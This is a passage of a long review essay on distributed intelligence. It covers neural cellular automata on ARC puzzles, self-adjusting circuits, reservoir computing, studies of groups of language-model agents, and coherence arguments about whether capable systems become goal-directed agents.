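Xu and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, trained a separate automaton for each puzzle, using only that puzzle's examples. They left out puzzles in which the grid changes size or a new colour appears in the test. The automata solved 23 of the remaining 172. One learned to draw a spiral from a few small examples and could then draw it on a grid 100 cells wide. The automata did badly when distant parts of the grid had to coordinate, because cells often settled on a colour before the information they needed had arrived. For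 example, whether a cell should be filled in can depend on whether the outline around it has a gap. An automaton trained to fill in closed shapes reproduced the examples but failed the test.

In *ARC-NCA*, Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) also trained each automaton from scratch and got similar results. One of their automata reached the correct answer but, with no cell able to detect that the whole grid was finished, kept running and settled on a grid with one pixel wrong.

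Etcheverry and colleagues got much further by first training a single automaton on many puzzles. They then adjusted its 3.5 million weights again for each test puzzle, using that puzzle's examples. It solved 48.8 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles with two attempts at each, and three such automata together solved 51.3 per cent. These are the best scores so far for automata of this kind. In 2026, ARC Prize verified scores of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both general-purpose models.

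| System | Weights | Training data | Puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Miikkulainen | About 10,000 per puzzle | The puzzle's own examples | 172 from the public training set | 13.4% |
| Guichard and colleagues, largest network | New network for each puzzle | The puzzle's own examples | 262 from the public evaluation set | 16.1% |
| Etcheverry and colleagues, three automata | 10.5 million | ARC training puzzles, generated examples and the puzzle's own examples | Public evaluation set | 51.3% |
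| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | Very large general collections of text, code and images | ARC Prize's semi-private set | 98% |

The gap of about 47 points doesn't show how much local rules lower the score, because the general models are almost certainly thousands of times larger, were trained on far more data, and were tested on different puzzles.

LoopViT is a fairer comparison. It is similar in size and training procedure to Etcheverry and colleagues' single automaton, but some of its layers connect every part of the grid to every other. It solved 60.1 per cent of the puzzles with about a thirtieth of the computation. But the automaton did better than TRM, another globally connected model, which had twice as many weights and solved 44.6 per cent. Strict locality therefore seems to be a handicap on these puzzles, though not an overwhelming one.

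The automaton's score also depends on help from outside the grid. A single run solves only 28 per cent of the puzzles. To reach 48.8 per cent, the researchers ran the automaton 3,264 times on altered versions of each puzzle, used a separate program to count the answers, and submitted the two most common. The cells also start with a learned code for the puzzle and weight their neighbours differently depending on their position in the grid.

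### A controller at training time

The more serious objection is that the designers have only moved the central controller from run time to training time. While the cells' rule is being learned, a computer compares the whole grid with a target and uses the result to correct every weight. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (Li, Ren and Lu, 2026) similarly classes supervised learning, in which a system learns from correct answers, as top-down engineering and doesn't count it as emergence.

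Etcheverry and colleagues concede that "training remains non-local". Their trainer can also be far larger than the automaton it produces. Training an automaton to solve Sudoku from images of handwritten digits took about three days on 64 machines.

However, the objection doesn't show that the finished automaton has a controller. Once training ends, engineers can delete the target and disconnect the computer, and the cells will still grow the butterfly or solve the maze.

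The objection does undermine the idea that the cells found the solution by themselves. Holland and Baum tried to solve credit assignment with payments between neighbouring rules, whereas backpropagation solves it centrally. An automaton trained with backpropagation therefore has to be retrained centrally when it meets a new kind of problem. An immune system can improve its detectors during an infection, using only local tests of which cells bind. To match this, a machine's parts would also have to learn from local information.

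### Circuits that adjust themselves

Some electrical circuits already do this on a small scale. At the University of Pennsylvania, Sam Dillavou, Menachem Stern, Andrea Liu and Douglas Durian built a network of adjustable resistors that trains itself by a method called coupled learning. Its inputs are voltages at some points in the network, and its outputs are the resulting voltages at others.

The method compares two states of the circuit. In the free state, the experimenters apply the inputs and let the outputs settle. In the clamped state, they apply the same inputs but hold the outputs slightly closer to the right answer. Each resistor then changes its conductance, $k$, which measures how easily current flows through it:

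$$\Delta k = c\,(V_{\text{free}}^2 - V_{\text{clamped}}^2)$$

$V$ is the voltage across that resistor alone, and $c$ sets the speed of learning.

Suppose two resistors in series, each with a conductance of 1, connect a 10-volt supply to ground, and the output is the voltage at the point between them. The output settles at 5 volts, but the target is 7, so the experimenters hold it at 6, halfway to the target. The voltage across the upper resistor falls from 5 to 4, and the voltage across the lower one rises from 5 to 6. If $c$ is 0.02, the upper conductance changes by 0.02 × (25 − 16) = 0.18, and the lower one by 0.02 × (25 − 36) = −0.22. When the experimenters release the output, it settles at 10 × 1.18 / (1.18 + 0.78), or about 6 volts. The rule for changing each resistor uses only the voltages across that resistor, not the target or the state of the other resistor.

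The first working circuit, which the team described in 2022, had 16 adjustable resistors. It contained two copies of the network, one free and one clamped, so that each resistor could compare its two voltages directly. It used a simpler version of the rule, in which each resistance goes up or down one step depending on which voltage is larger. The team trained the circuit to produce chosen output voltages, to fit straight-line relationships, and to sort irises into three species from four measurements of each flower. It classified more than 95 per cent of the flowers correctly, and it could learn again after the researchers damaged it. In 2024, the team reported a version built from transistors that also learned tasks that no network of ordinary resistors can do, such as giving a high output only when exactly one of two inputs is high.

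These circuits answer part of the objection, because no computer calculates a correction for each resistor. When the experimenters move an output, the currents shift throughout the circuit, and the change in voltage across each resistor indicates which way it should adjust. The goal still comes from outside, since somebody has to supply the right answers and hold the outputs near them.

The tasks are very easy by current standards, though. Statisticians have used the iris measurements as a textbook example since the 1930s, and simple methods classify them about as well. Nobody has yet shown that coupled learning can train anything comparable to the ARC automaton, which has millions of weights.

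### Letting a material do the work

Reservoir computing avoids training the parts at all. An engineer feeds signals into something that already responds in complicated ways, such as a random neural network or a tank of water, and trains only a readout. The readout is a weighted sum of measurements:

$$y(t) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i(t)$$

Each $x_i$ is a measurement of the material at time $t$, such as the height of the water at one point, and $y$ is the output. A standard statistical calculation gives the best weights, $w_i$, so the computer doesn't have to trace errors back through the material.

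This leaves the material to retain traces of recent inputs, as a pond does while ripples from several pebbles are still crossing it. It also has to combine the inputs in ways that a weighted sum can't.

Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two taps, $a$ and $b$, is on, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ works, because if each tap gives 1 by itself, both together give 2. But if the two streams produce a wave, $ab$, that appears only when both taps are on, the readout can calculate $a + b - 2ab$, which is right in every case. In 2003, Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka solved this problem with motors that stirred a tank of water and a camera that filmed the surface. They also used the tank to distinguish recordings of the words "zero" and "one".

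Solé and colleagues propose reservoir computing as a general way to understand basal cognition. Touching a slime mould disturbs the flows already moving through its body. The disturbance lasts for a while, so a simple local response can depend on what happened earlier. They note that researchers have also built reservoirs from soft bodies and from chemical networks inside cells.

In the usual laboratory version, however, only the readout learns. It gathers measurements from across the reservoir into one place, which makes the system more centralised at run time than a neural cellular automaton. A slime mould has no obvious part that could serve as this readout. The comparison works better if many local readouts each control a small part of the body, but biologists would then have to explain how each readout acquires suitable weights.

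### Evolution as a trainer

A defender of trained automata can reply that natural selection trained living systems too. It adjusted the timing of harvester ants' foraging according to how many daughter colonies each colony produced, which is a result of the whole colony. If training on such results counted as central control, ant colonies would also have a hidden controller, and the critic would have no example left of a system without one.

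This is a good reply to the claim that trained automata are really centralised, but evolution and backpropagation are not equivalent. Natural selection has no target, and nobody collects the results. It also supplies much less information, because a colony's whole life produces a single outcome, while backpropagation gives each weight in the butterfly's network a separate correction in every round.

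Experiments with simulated evolution fall somewhere in between. In the 1990s, Mitchell, James Crutchfield and Rajarshi Das bred rules for the majority task with a row of black and white cells. Their program gave each rule a single score, the share of starting rows it got right, then copied and mutated the best rules. The best one was right for about 77 per cent of random rows, slightly fewer than the rule Gács and his colleagues had devised by hand. In 1998, Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack bred difficult starting rows alongside the rules and beat the hand-devised rule, reaching about 86 per cent.

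A search can therefore find a better local rule than people did, without a separate correction for each part. But a program still had to score the rules and choose among them, and a rule of this kind has only 128 entries. A search that gets one score per attempt would take far longer to set millions of weights.

### No leader in an ordinary network

An ordinary neural network has no unit that controls the others either. In the network behind a language model, each unit adds up its inputs, applies a simple function and passes on the result. What the model has learned is spread over billions of weights. Distributed processing alone therefore doesn't set a system apart from mainstream AI.

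Etcheverry and colleagues accept this, describing centralisation as a matter of degree and treating the neural cellular automaton as a special case of a familiar type of network. In a transformer, a unit can draw on information from anywhere in the text so far, and the units in a layer work in step, whereas an automaton's cells usually read only their neighbours and don't need a shared clock. Etcheverry and colleagues hope that such designs will suit low-power, fault-tolerant hardware, but they estimated only the amount of arithmetic and did not measure energy use.

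Cells with learned local rules and no leader can still be part of a system that acts as an agent. Guichard and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Alexandre Variengien and colleagues connected a neural cellular automaton to a simulated cart and trained the automaton to keep a pole balanced on the cart. Together, the cells and the cart sensed their surroundings and acted to reach a goal, as a textbook agent does.

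## Do groups of language models form a distributed intelligence?

Large language models can write programs and solve mathematics problems alone, so a group of them would be a distributed system with far more capable parts than a neural cellular automaton, whose cells can do almost nothing by themselves. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) predict that advanced AI will take this form. They expect intelligence to grow like a city, through billions of people and AI agents working together in shifting groups. Institutions, such as digital versions of courts and markets, would keep them in check. They reject the idea of a "singularity" in which one enormous mind keeps improving itself until it far surpasses humanity.

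Their argument is partly historical. They think each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of joining minds together. Primates that lived in larger groups became more intelligent, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing how they affected the wider economy.

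This history isn't enough to predict what AI will do. People have to divide up knowledge because nobody can read every book, but a language model learns from a large share of what people have written. Evans and colleagues themselves describe its parameters as a compressed residue of human communication. A single model may therefore contain much of what used to require a society. Their prediction depends more on their evidence from AI than on this history, and that evidence covers both groups of models and what happens inside one model.

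### Voices in a single text

Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write out their working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, argue that this working resembles a discussion among several people, and that the resemblance helps explain why these models do well.

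The researchers gave 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then searched the answers for signs of conversation. R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. The comparison adjusted for the reasoning models' longer answers.

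Gemini also estimated how many voices each text contained. It completed a ten-item personality questionnaire for each voice, described its expertise, and assigned every word in the text to a voice. When R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini found seven voices, including one that suggested alternatives and one that objected when an alternative changed the meaning. It found only one in the ordinary model's version.

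To check this method, the researchers removed the speakers' names from 1,196 transcripts of public debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86, where 1 would be perfect). Gemini assigned 82 per cent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But every debate had two to eight speakers, so the check doesn't show whether Gemini can recognise one person arguing with themselves.

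The researchers also tested whether making a model more conversational would make it more accurate. They used a model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to imitate R1, which has 671 billion. With a sparse autoencoder, they separated the smaller model's activity into 32,768 features, each associated with a certain kind of text. One feature was active on words like "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation, and about two-thirds of its activity occurred in conversations.

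They amplified this feature while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, it had to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which it could do with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

This is a large effect, but it may have little to do with conversation. With the feature amplified, the model also checked its results against the target about six more times per puzzle. A person working alone who says "Oh, wait" and checks a sum will also make fewer mistakes. Kim, Lai and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the gain to checking and three other problem-solving strategies. But the rest includes any effect that their counts of these strategies missed, so they can't credit all of it to conversation.

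Amplifying a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems to come from something particular to the surprise feature rather than from conversation in general.

Conversation may help more during training. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for correct answers and a required format. As its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, it increasingly questioned and contradicted itself, although they didn't reward it for this. In a second experiment, they first trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 rounds of rewards, accuracy was 38 per cent for the Qwen model trained on dialogues and 28 per cent for the one trained on monologues. For small Llama models, the figures after 150 rounds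 were 40 per cent and about 18 per cent. A Qwen model trained on neither kind of text eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so for Qwen, dialogue mainly made learning faster.

Evans and colleagues claim more than these results support. They write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of R1 and QwQ-32B on hard reasoning tasks. The experiments that changed a model's behaviour used much smaller models, mostly on simple arithmetic. For R1 and QwQ-32B, the evidence is a statistical analysis of which behaviours accompany correct answers.

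Even if dialogue improves reasoning, a text with several voices doesn't require several thinkers. A playwright can write an argument between five characters. One network produces every word of R1's text, and its input includes everything the voices have said so far. Scouts in a swarm of bees visit different sites, so together they have information that no single bee has, but the voices in R1's text have no private information to pool. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

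### Better than the best member

Separate models can at least have different information. To decide whether they form a collective intelligence, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, use the condition

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is what member $i$ achieves alone, $\mathcal{I}$ is how the members interact, and $g$ is what the group achieves. The group must do better than its best member acting alone, without having been given a hierarchy or a set procedure. Beating the average member is not enough, because a group could do that by letting its best member answer every question.

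A group can still meet this condition just by using more computing. Suppose a model solves one kind of puzzle 30 per cent of the time, and the answers are easy to check. Five copies working separately will find at least one correct answer 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The group beats its best member by 53 percentage points without any communication between the copies, but one copy with five attempts would do equally well.

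Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, therefore propose a measure called collaboration gain:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S}$$

$\Phi_M$ is the group's performance, and $\Phi_S$ is the best a single agent can do with the same total resources. In the puzzle example, both are 83 per cent, so $\Gamma$ is 1 and the agents gain nothing by working together. The result depends on which resource researchers hold equal, such as the amount of text or the number of attempts. Fan and colleagues let researchers choose the resource to suit the task.

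### Two million agents that rarely reply

Li and colleagues tested their condition on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Evans and colleagues see as an early glimpse of the future they predict. Its more than two million agents browse, post and comment without a person directing each step. Li's team added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members but posted test problems.

The hardest test used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of problems at the limits of expert knowledge. Only 35 of the posts received comments. At least one comment was correct for 4 questions, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer for 3. Two of the models that agents on Moltbook use most often, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent of the full set when working alone.

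The next test required agents to combine information. One of the researchers' agents posted a school-level arithmetic question, and their other agents supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. For example, one comment might give the number of games a basketball player had played and another her points per game. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply from Moltbook's own agents. The other 10 got 17 comments, 12 of which attempted an answer, and 11 of those answers were right.

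In the easiest test, agents had to continue a count by reading the last number and posting the next. Of 50 posts, 35 got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the others continued the count correctly. Ordinary posts also attracted little discussion. Even under the most popular ones, the chain of replies averaged only 1.5 comments deep.

These results are strong evidence that putting many capable agents in one place doesn't make them a collective intelligence. They are much weaker evidence on whether language models reason better together, because so few agents took part. On the 35 questions with comments, the discussions reached 3 correct answers, while GPT-5.2 alone got 5 right in one set of results and 3 in another. The researchers also removed comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models. Three models did better with the comments, five did worse and one did the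 same, but most of these changes were no more than two questions.

The low response rate points to a difference between these agents and the parts of other distributed systems. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, note that a language-model agent can ignore a message, whereas a cell in a cellular automaton has to apply its rule at every update. Ants, too, usually follow a trail they come across. Nothing on Moltbook makes agents respond to one another as reliably, so useful information usually stays in the post that contains it.

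Agents sometimes coordinate without detailed instructions. Li and colleagues cite a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for 25 language-model agents. Park's team gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and the agents passed on invitations and turned up together.

### When a group beats a single agent

Engineers can also tell agents how to work together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group:

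- In an independent group, the members work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, one agent divides up the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised group, all the members discuss the task directly with one another.
- A hybrid group has a coordinating agent but also lets members talk to each other.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the same tools, instructions and limit on the total number of steps. If the limit were 30, a single agent could take all 30 steps, while each member of a group of three could take 10.

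The table shows the average score of single agents on four kinds of task, and how much higher or lower the groups' scores were as a percentage of that score.

| Task | Single agent | Independent group | Centralised group | Decentralised group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work with software tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
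| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Groups did much better at financial analysis because members could investigate different sources at the same time. A single agent had to look through news and company filings one after another and often ran out of steps before covering enough of them.

Minecraft tasks contain little work to divide among agents. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the right place and crafted the wall, which took three turns. A centralised group assigned one member to find the recipe, another to check the available materials and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every member could already see the materials. The group then used more of its limited steps on messages.

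Dividing a task among agents also divides their knowledge of it. A single agent can refer to everything it has done so far, but members of a group have to summarise their work for each other, and each summary leaves something out. This matters most when each step depends on the details of the previous one.

Decentralised groups did better than centralised ones on three of the four kinds of task and nearly as well on the fourth, which gives little support to the idea that a distributed system needs a leader. Communication seems to have mattered more than having a leader, since both kinds of group did better on all four than groups whose models worked independently.

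In the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, groups of agents failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The study also reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent groups but only 4.4 in centralised ones. These factors estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. They make the effect of a coordinator that checks the work look larger than it is, though one may still prevent some mistakes.

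The researchers also tested software repairs and command-line tasks, with only 20 problems of each kind. All the groups did worse than single agents at software repairs, by 2 to 15 per cent. On the command-line tasks, independent groups did 2 per cent better than single agents and centralised groups did 19 per cent worse. With so few problems, one or two lucky answers could account for the smaller differences.

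Across all six kinds of task, groups tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could succeed more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there is then less room for improvement but the overhead of coordination remains. The decentralised groups' small gain at office work was an exception. The researchers' statistical model explained about 37 per cent of the variation in scores. It was better at identifying the best design, which it did in 87 per cent of the cases they had held back to test it.

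The comparison is fairer than most, but the budgets were not fully equal. Although the limit on steps was the same, centralised groups took nearly four times as many turns as single agents, and hybrid groups took about six times as many. If a user pays for every turn, some of the groups' success at financial analysis came from spending more, and collaboration gain would be lower than the table shows.

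The pattern agrees with the results of *Economy of Minds*, in which a market of prompts beat a single agent on company finances but did not, on average, beat a single model on mathematics. The best size for a group is probably modest. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when groups built web applications, each agent used the least text in groups of about eight and more in larger groups. Text use doesn't measure quality, so larger groups might still have produced better applications.

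*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) suggests why the gains are so uneven. Human groups benefit both from working in parallel and from having members with different skills. Most AI groups consist of the same model, or similar ones, with different instructions. Much of their gain comes from working in parallel, which helps with financial research but not with building a wall. Researchers don't yet know whether a group of near-identical models can achieve more than this. If it can't, engineers may need to train members on different material, much as an immune system relies on cells with different receptors.

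Genewein and colleagues also point out that AI groups could be more centralised than human organisations. A human manager can talk to only a few people at a time, so large companies need many layers of management, but an AI manager might communicate with every worker directly. This fits Seeley's view that insect colonies lack a centre mainly because they have no fast way to bring information together. AI systems can bring information together quickly, so a society of AI agents need not resemble an insect colony or even a city.

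### Coordinating without talking

A group's score doesn't show whether its members coordinate or work independently. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies coordination with a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

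Suppose that ten agents must guess whole numbers that add up to 57. If they all guess 5, the sum is 50, which is too low. If they all then guess 6, the sum is 60, which is too high. Agents that follow the same strategy will go back and forth between these guesses forever. To succeed, they have to behave differently from one another, for example with three guessing 5 and seven guessing 6.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that the parts provide together but not separately. Imagine a lamp that lights up only when two tossed coins match. Knowing one coin tells you nothing about the lamp, but knowing both tells you whether it is on. One of his measures is

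$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, or how far the sum is from the target, and $X_{k,t}$ is based on agent $k$'s guess. $I$ is mutual information, which Weinbaum and Veitas also used in their cluster index. $S$ is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' separate guesses do in total. It can be negative even when there is synergy, because the total counts information shared by several agents more than once.

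He ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three sets of instructions. The first explained only the game. The second also gave every agent a personality and a life history, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

On average, $S$ was above zero with all three sets of instructions. But only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups had statistically significant results at the usual threshold, and about 5 per cent would be expected to by chance alone. The evidence for synergy therefore comes from combining many groups, and can't show that any particular group had it.

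Agents given personalities in their instructions were more likely to settle into distinct roles, and those also told to consider the other agents were more likely still. The guesses of three agents taken together helped to predict the group's next error only in this last condition. Even so, the groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions.

Synergy alone did not predict success. Groups did better when they combined it with redundancy, which here means that agents' guesses gave overlapping information. Riedl interprets this as a need for agents to pursue the same goal while contributing different things. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses his results to argue that researchers should measure synergy before they describe a group as more than the sum of its parts. This would prevent some unsupported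 claims, but a group can have synergy and still do worse than one agent.

The game, for example, is difficult only because control is divided among several agents. A single player who controlled the whole sum could halve the range with each guess and find any target from 1 to 1,000 in at most ten guesses. In an earlier experiment with groups of 3 to 15, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent, so a group of ten had a little over half the odds of a group of three.

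Stronger reasoning didn't always help either. The agents based on Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck trying to work out what the others were thinking. Ants avoid this problem because they respond to the trail and don't need to reason about each other.

### Groups made of agents

Moltbook, the players of Riedl's game and decentralised groups are non-agents in the sense that they have no central controller, while centralised and hybrid groups have a coordinating agent. A single reasoning model has no controller among its voices, but one network produces them all. Kim, Gu and colleagues count a model that reflects on its own work as a single agent, so by their definition R1 is one agent, regardless of how many voices Gemini identifies in its text.

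Most of the groups have a represented goal. Unlike an ant, every player in Riedl's game receives instructions that describe what the group has to achieve. The groups that did well at financial analysis also had written tasks. Moltbook comes closer to having no goal, since its members share a website but not a task, and it solved almost none of the problems it received. This comparison can't show that a group needs a written goal, because Moltbook's agents also communicated much less.

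Some groups of agents have clearer boundaries than others. An experimenter who sets up ten agents knows exactly which ones belong. Membership would be much harder to determine in the society that Evans and colleagues expect, where agents copy themselves, give the copies parts of a problem and later recombine the results. An observer could count the copies as new members or as temporary parts of the original agent.

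The members of a group of language models are agents, whatever the group is like as a whole. Najarro and colleagues describe units that remember past events, use tools and begin actions without a prompt, so each unit has far more agency than a thermostat. These groups are therefore closer to a market than to a neural cellular automaton. Their successes are evidence that intelligence can be spread over several agents, but not that it can exist without agents.

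A group of language models might itself become an agent. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI agents could form "group agents", such as fully automated companies, whose goals differ from those of their members.

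## Would a capable distributed system become an agent?

A capable system that starts with no central controller and no goal of its own may not stay that way. Traders could exploit its inconsistencies until somebody fixed them, and rivals with clear goals could outcompete it. Natural selection, or the system's own rules for settling disagreements, could also combine its parts into a single agent.

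### Draining a system of its money

Suppose a system prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay £1 to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and £10. A trader gives it a cherry for the apple and £1, then a banana for the cherry and £1, then the apple for the banana and £1. The system has its apple back but has only £7 left, and two more rounds will leave it with £1.

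In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) uses a cycle like this to introduce a method for defending rules of rationality. The aim is to show that anyone who breaks a given rule would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance which choices they would face.

A system without a centre can fall into such a cycle even if each of its parts has consistent preferences. Suppose three modules decide by majority vote. The first ranks the fruits apple, banana, cherry; the second ranks them banana, cherry, apple; and the third ranks them cherry, apple, banana. By two votes to one, the group prefers the apple to the banana, the banana to the cherry, and the cherry to the apple. The trader can therefore drain the group, although each module alone would refuse at least one of the trades.

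Many writers on AI safety have concluded that capable systems will stop making such losses and so come to resemble agents with a single goal. They rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences that meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the system prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
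- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

According to the theorem, a system meets these conditions if and only if we can describe it as maximising expected utility, the average of some score weighted by how likely each outcome is.

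The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that this description fits any behaviour. A robot that twitches on the floor maximises a score that gives it 1 point for exactly those twitches and 0 for anything else. The buyer of fruit may enjoy trading, just as a person can pay to fly to Paris and back without being cheated by the airline. So a system can maximise expected utility without having a goal in the ordinary sense of an outcome that it works towards in many different situations.

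In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts Shah's logic but thinks it doesn't address which behaviour is likely. In one of her examples, a software assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. An observer could invent a scoring rule under which these choices are ideal. But if the assistant's workings favour saving money, it has a reason to change, and so do its makers. Grace expects the repaired assistant to behave like the old one but waste less, not to behave like the twitching robot.

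This is a good answer to Shah, but it doesn't show how strong the pressure is. Grace points out that people still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She also allows that the argument may not apply to a system that has tendencies but nothing like preferences. An ant colony may be such a system. No part of it could notice that the colony was going round in circles, so only natural selection could correct the fault.

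The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects an earlier step of the argument. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem shows a system must maximise expected utility to avoid choices that are worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation, and money-pump arguments rest on assumptions that may be false.

Thornley mainly disputes the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. Suppose a person can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still can't choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, so their preferences are incomplete.

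A gap in someone's preferences seems to leave them open to exploitation. Someone who has the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, then later swap the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar for nothing. Thornley's solution is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. A person who has given up the egg and the dollar would then keep the album rather than accept the egg alone. He shows that this policy never requires anyone to act against their preferences, provided they know which trades are coming, can plan ahead, and have transitive preferences.

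The last proviso may be hard to meet. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory of choice for incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys the principle that nobody should prefer an option to an alternative that never does worse. This violation would make money pumps possible again.

Thornley's policy also requires remembering every rejected option. That is easy for one program, but in a distributed system one part may make the first trade and another the second, so the parts would need a shared record. An ant trail is a kind of shared record, but it only shows where ants have found food.

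The coherence argument therefore gives some reason to expect that a system with preferences will become less wasteful as it becomes more capable. It doesn't show that the system will end up with one goal, or that a system without preferences will acquire any.

### Tools and agents in competition

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that a system that only gives advice will lose to one that acts, because a person has to read the advice and carry it out, which is slow. In share trading, for example, the delay alone could ruin a business. He also argued that agents learn better and give better answers because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem, so even a developer who wants only good advice has a reason to train an agent.

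In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative called comprehensive AI services. One service might translate documents and another design computer chips, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. Services that develop software would build new services for new kinds of tasks. The collection could then learn to do anything, although no part of it pursued a long-term goal across the world at large. Drexler added that a collection of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent, because there is no standard way to combine their utilities. The three modules that vote on fruit are a small example.

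By 2026, Gwern was clearly right that developers would build systems that act. Genewein and colleagues report that AI recently found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. In another case, AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. That is at least 25 lines a minute, day and night, so a person could not have approved each step.

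Drexler was also right in one respect, because each of these jobs had a definite end and developers did not need to give a system a permanent goal to get it done. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They think much of today's AI work will then become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers, which is close to Drexler's picture of a market in services. They make an exception for contests such as attacking and defending computer networks, where each side needs the best models it can get.

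Drexler's design has fared less well. He expected general ability to come from many specialised services, but the leading laboratories mostly sell one general model that does different jobs according to its instructions. Each job is also becoming less limited. An agent that can do a week's worth of human work has much more opportunity to pursue a goal than one that translates a page.

Competition has therefore turned the parts into agents without turning the whole into one. Thousands of AI agents working for different customers are no more a single agent than the traders in a wheat market. The whole would become an agent only if something bound the parts together.

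### How evolution bound parts together

Evolution has turned distributed systems into agents many times. It has also made many nervous systems more centralised, a separate trend that is easily confused with the first.

Solé and colleagues describe how the nervous systems of animals with a left and a right side evolved from scattered networks towards separate control centres. They connect the evolution of brains with movement. A fish that meets a predator has to turn left or right as a whole, so it must quickly combine signals from both sides of its body.

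In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described how units that once reproduced separately became parts of larger individuals. For example, single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. According to Solé and colleagues, such a transition requires ways to coordinate the parts, suppress conflict among them and pass on the group's traits together.

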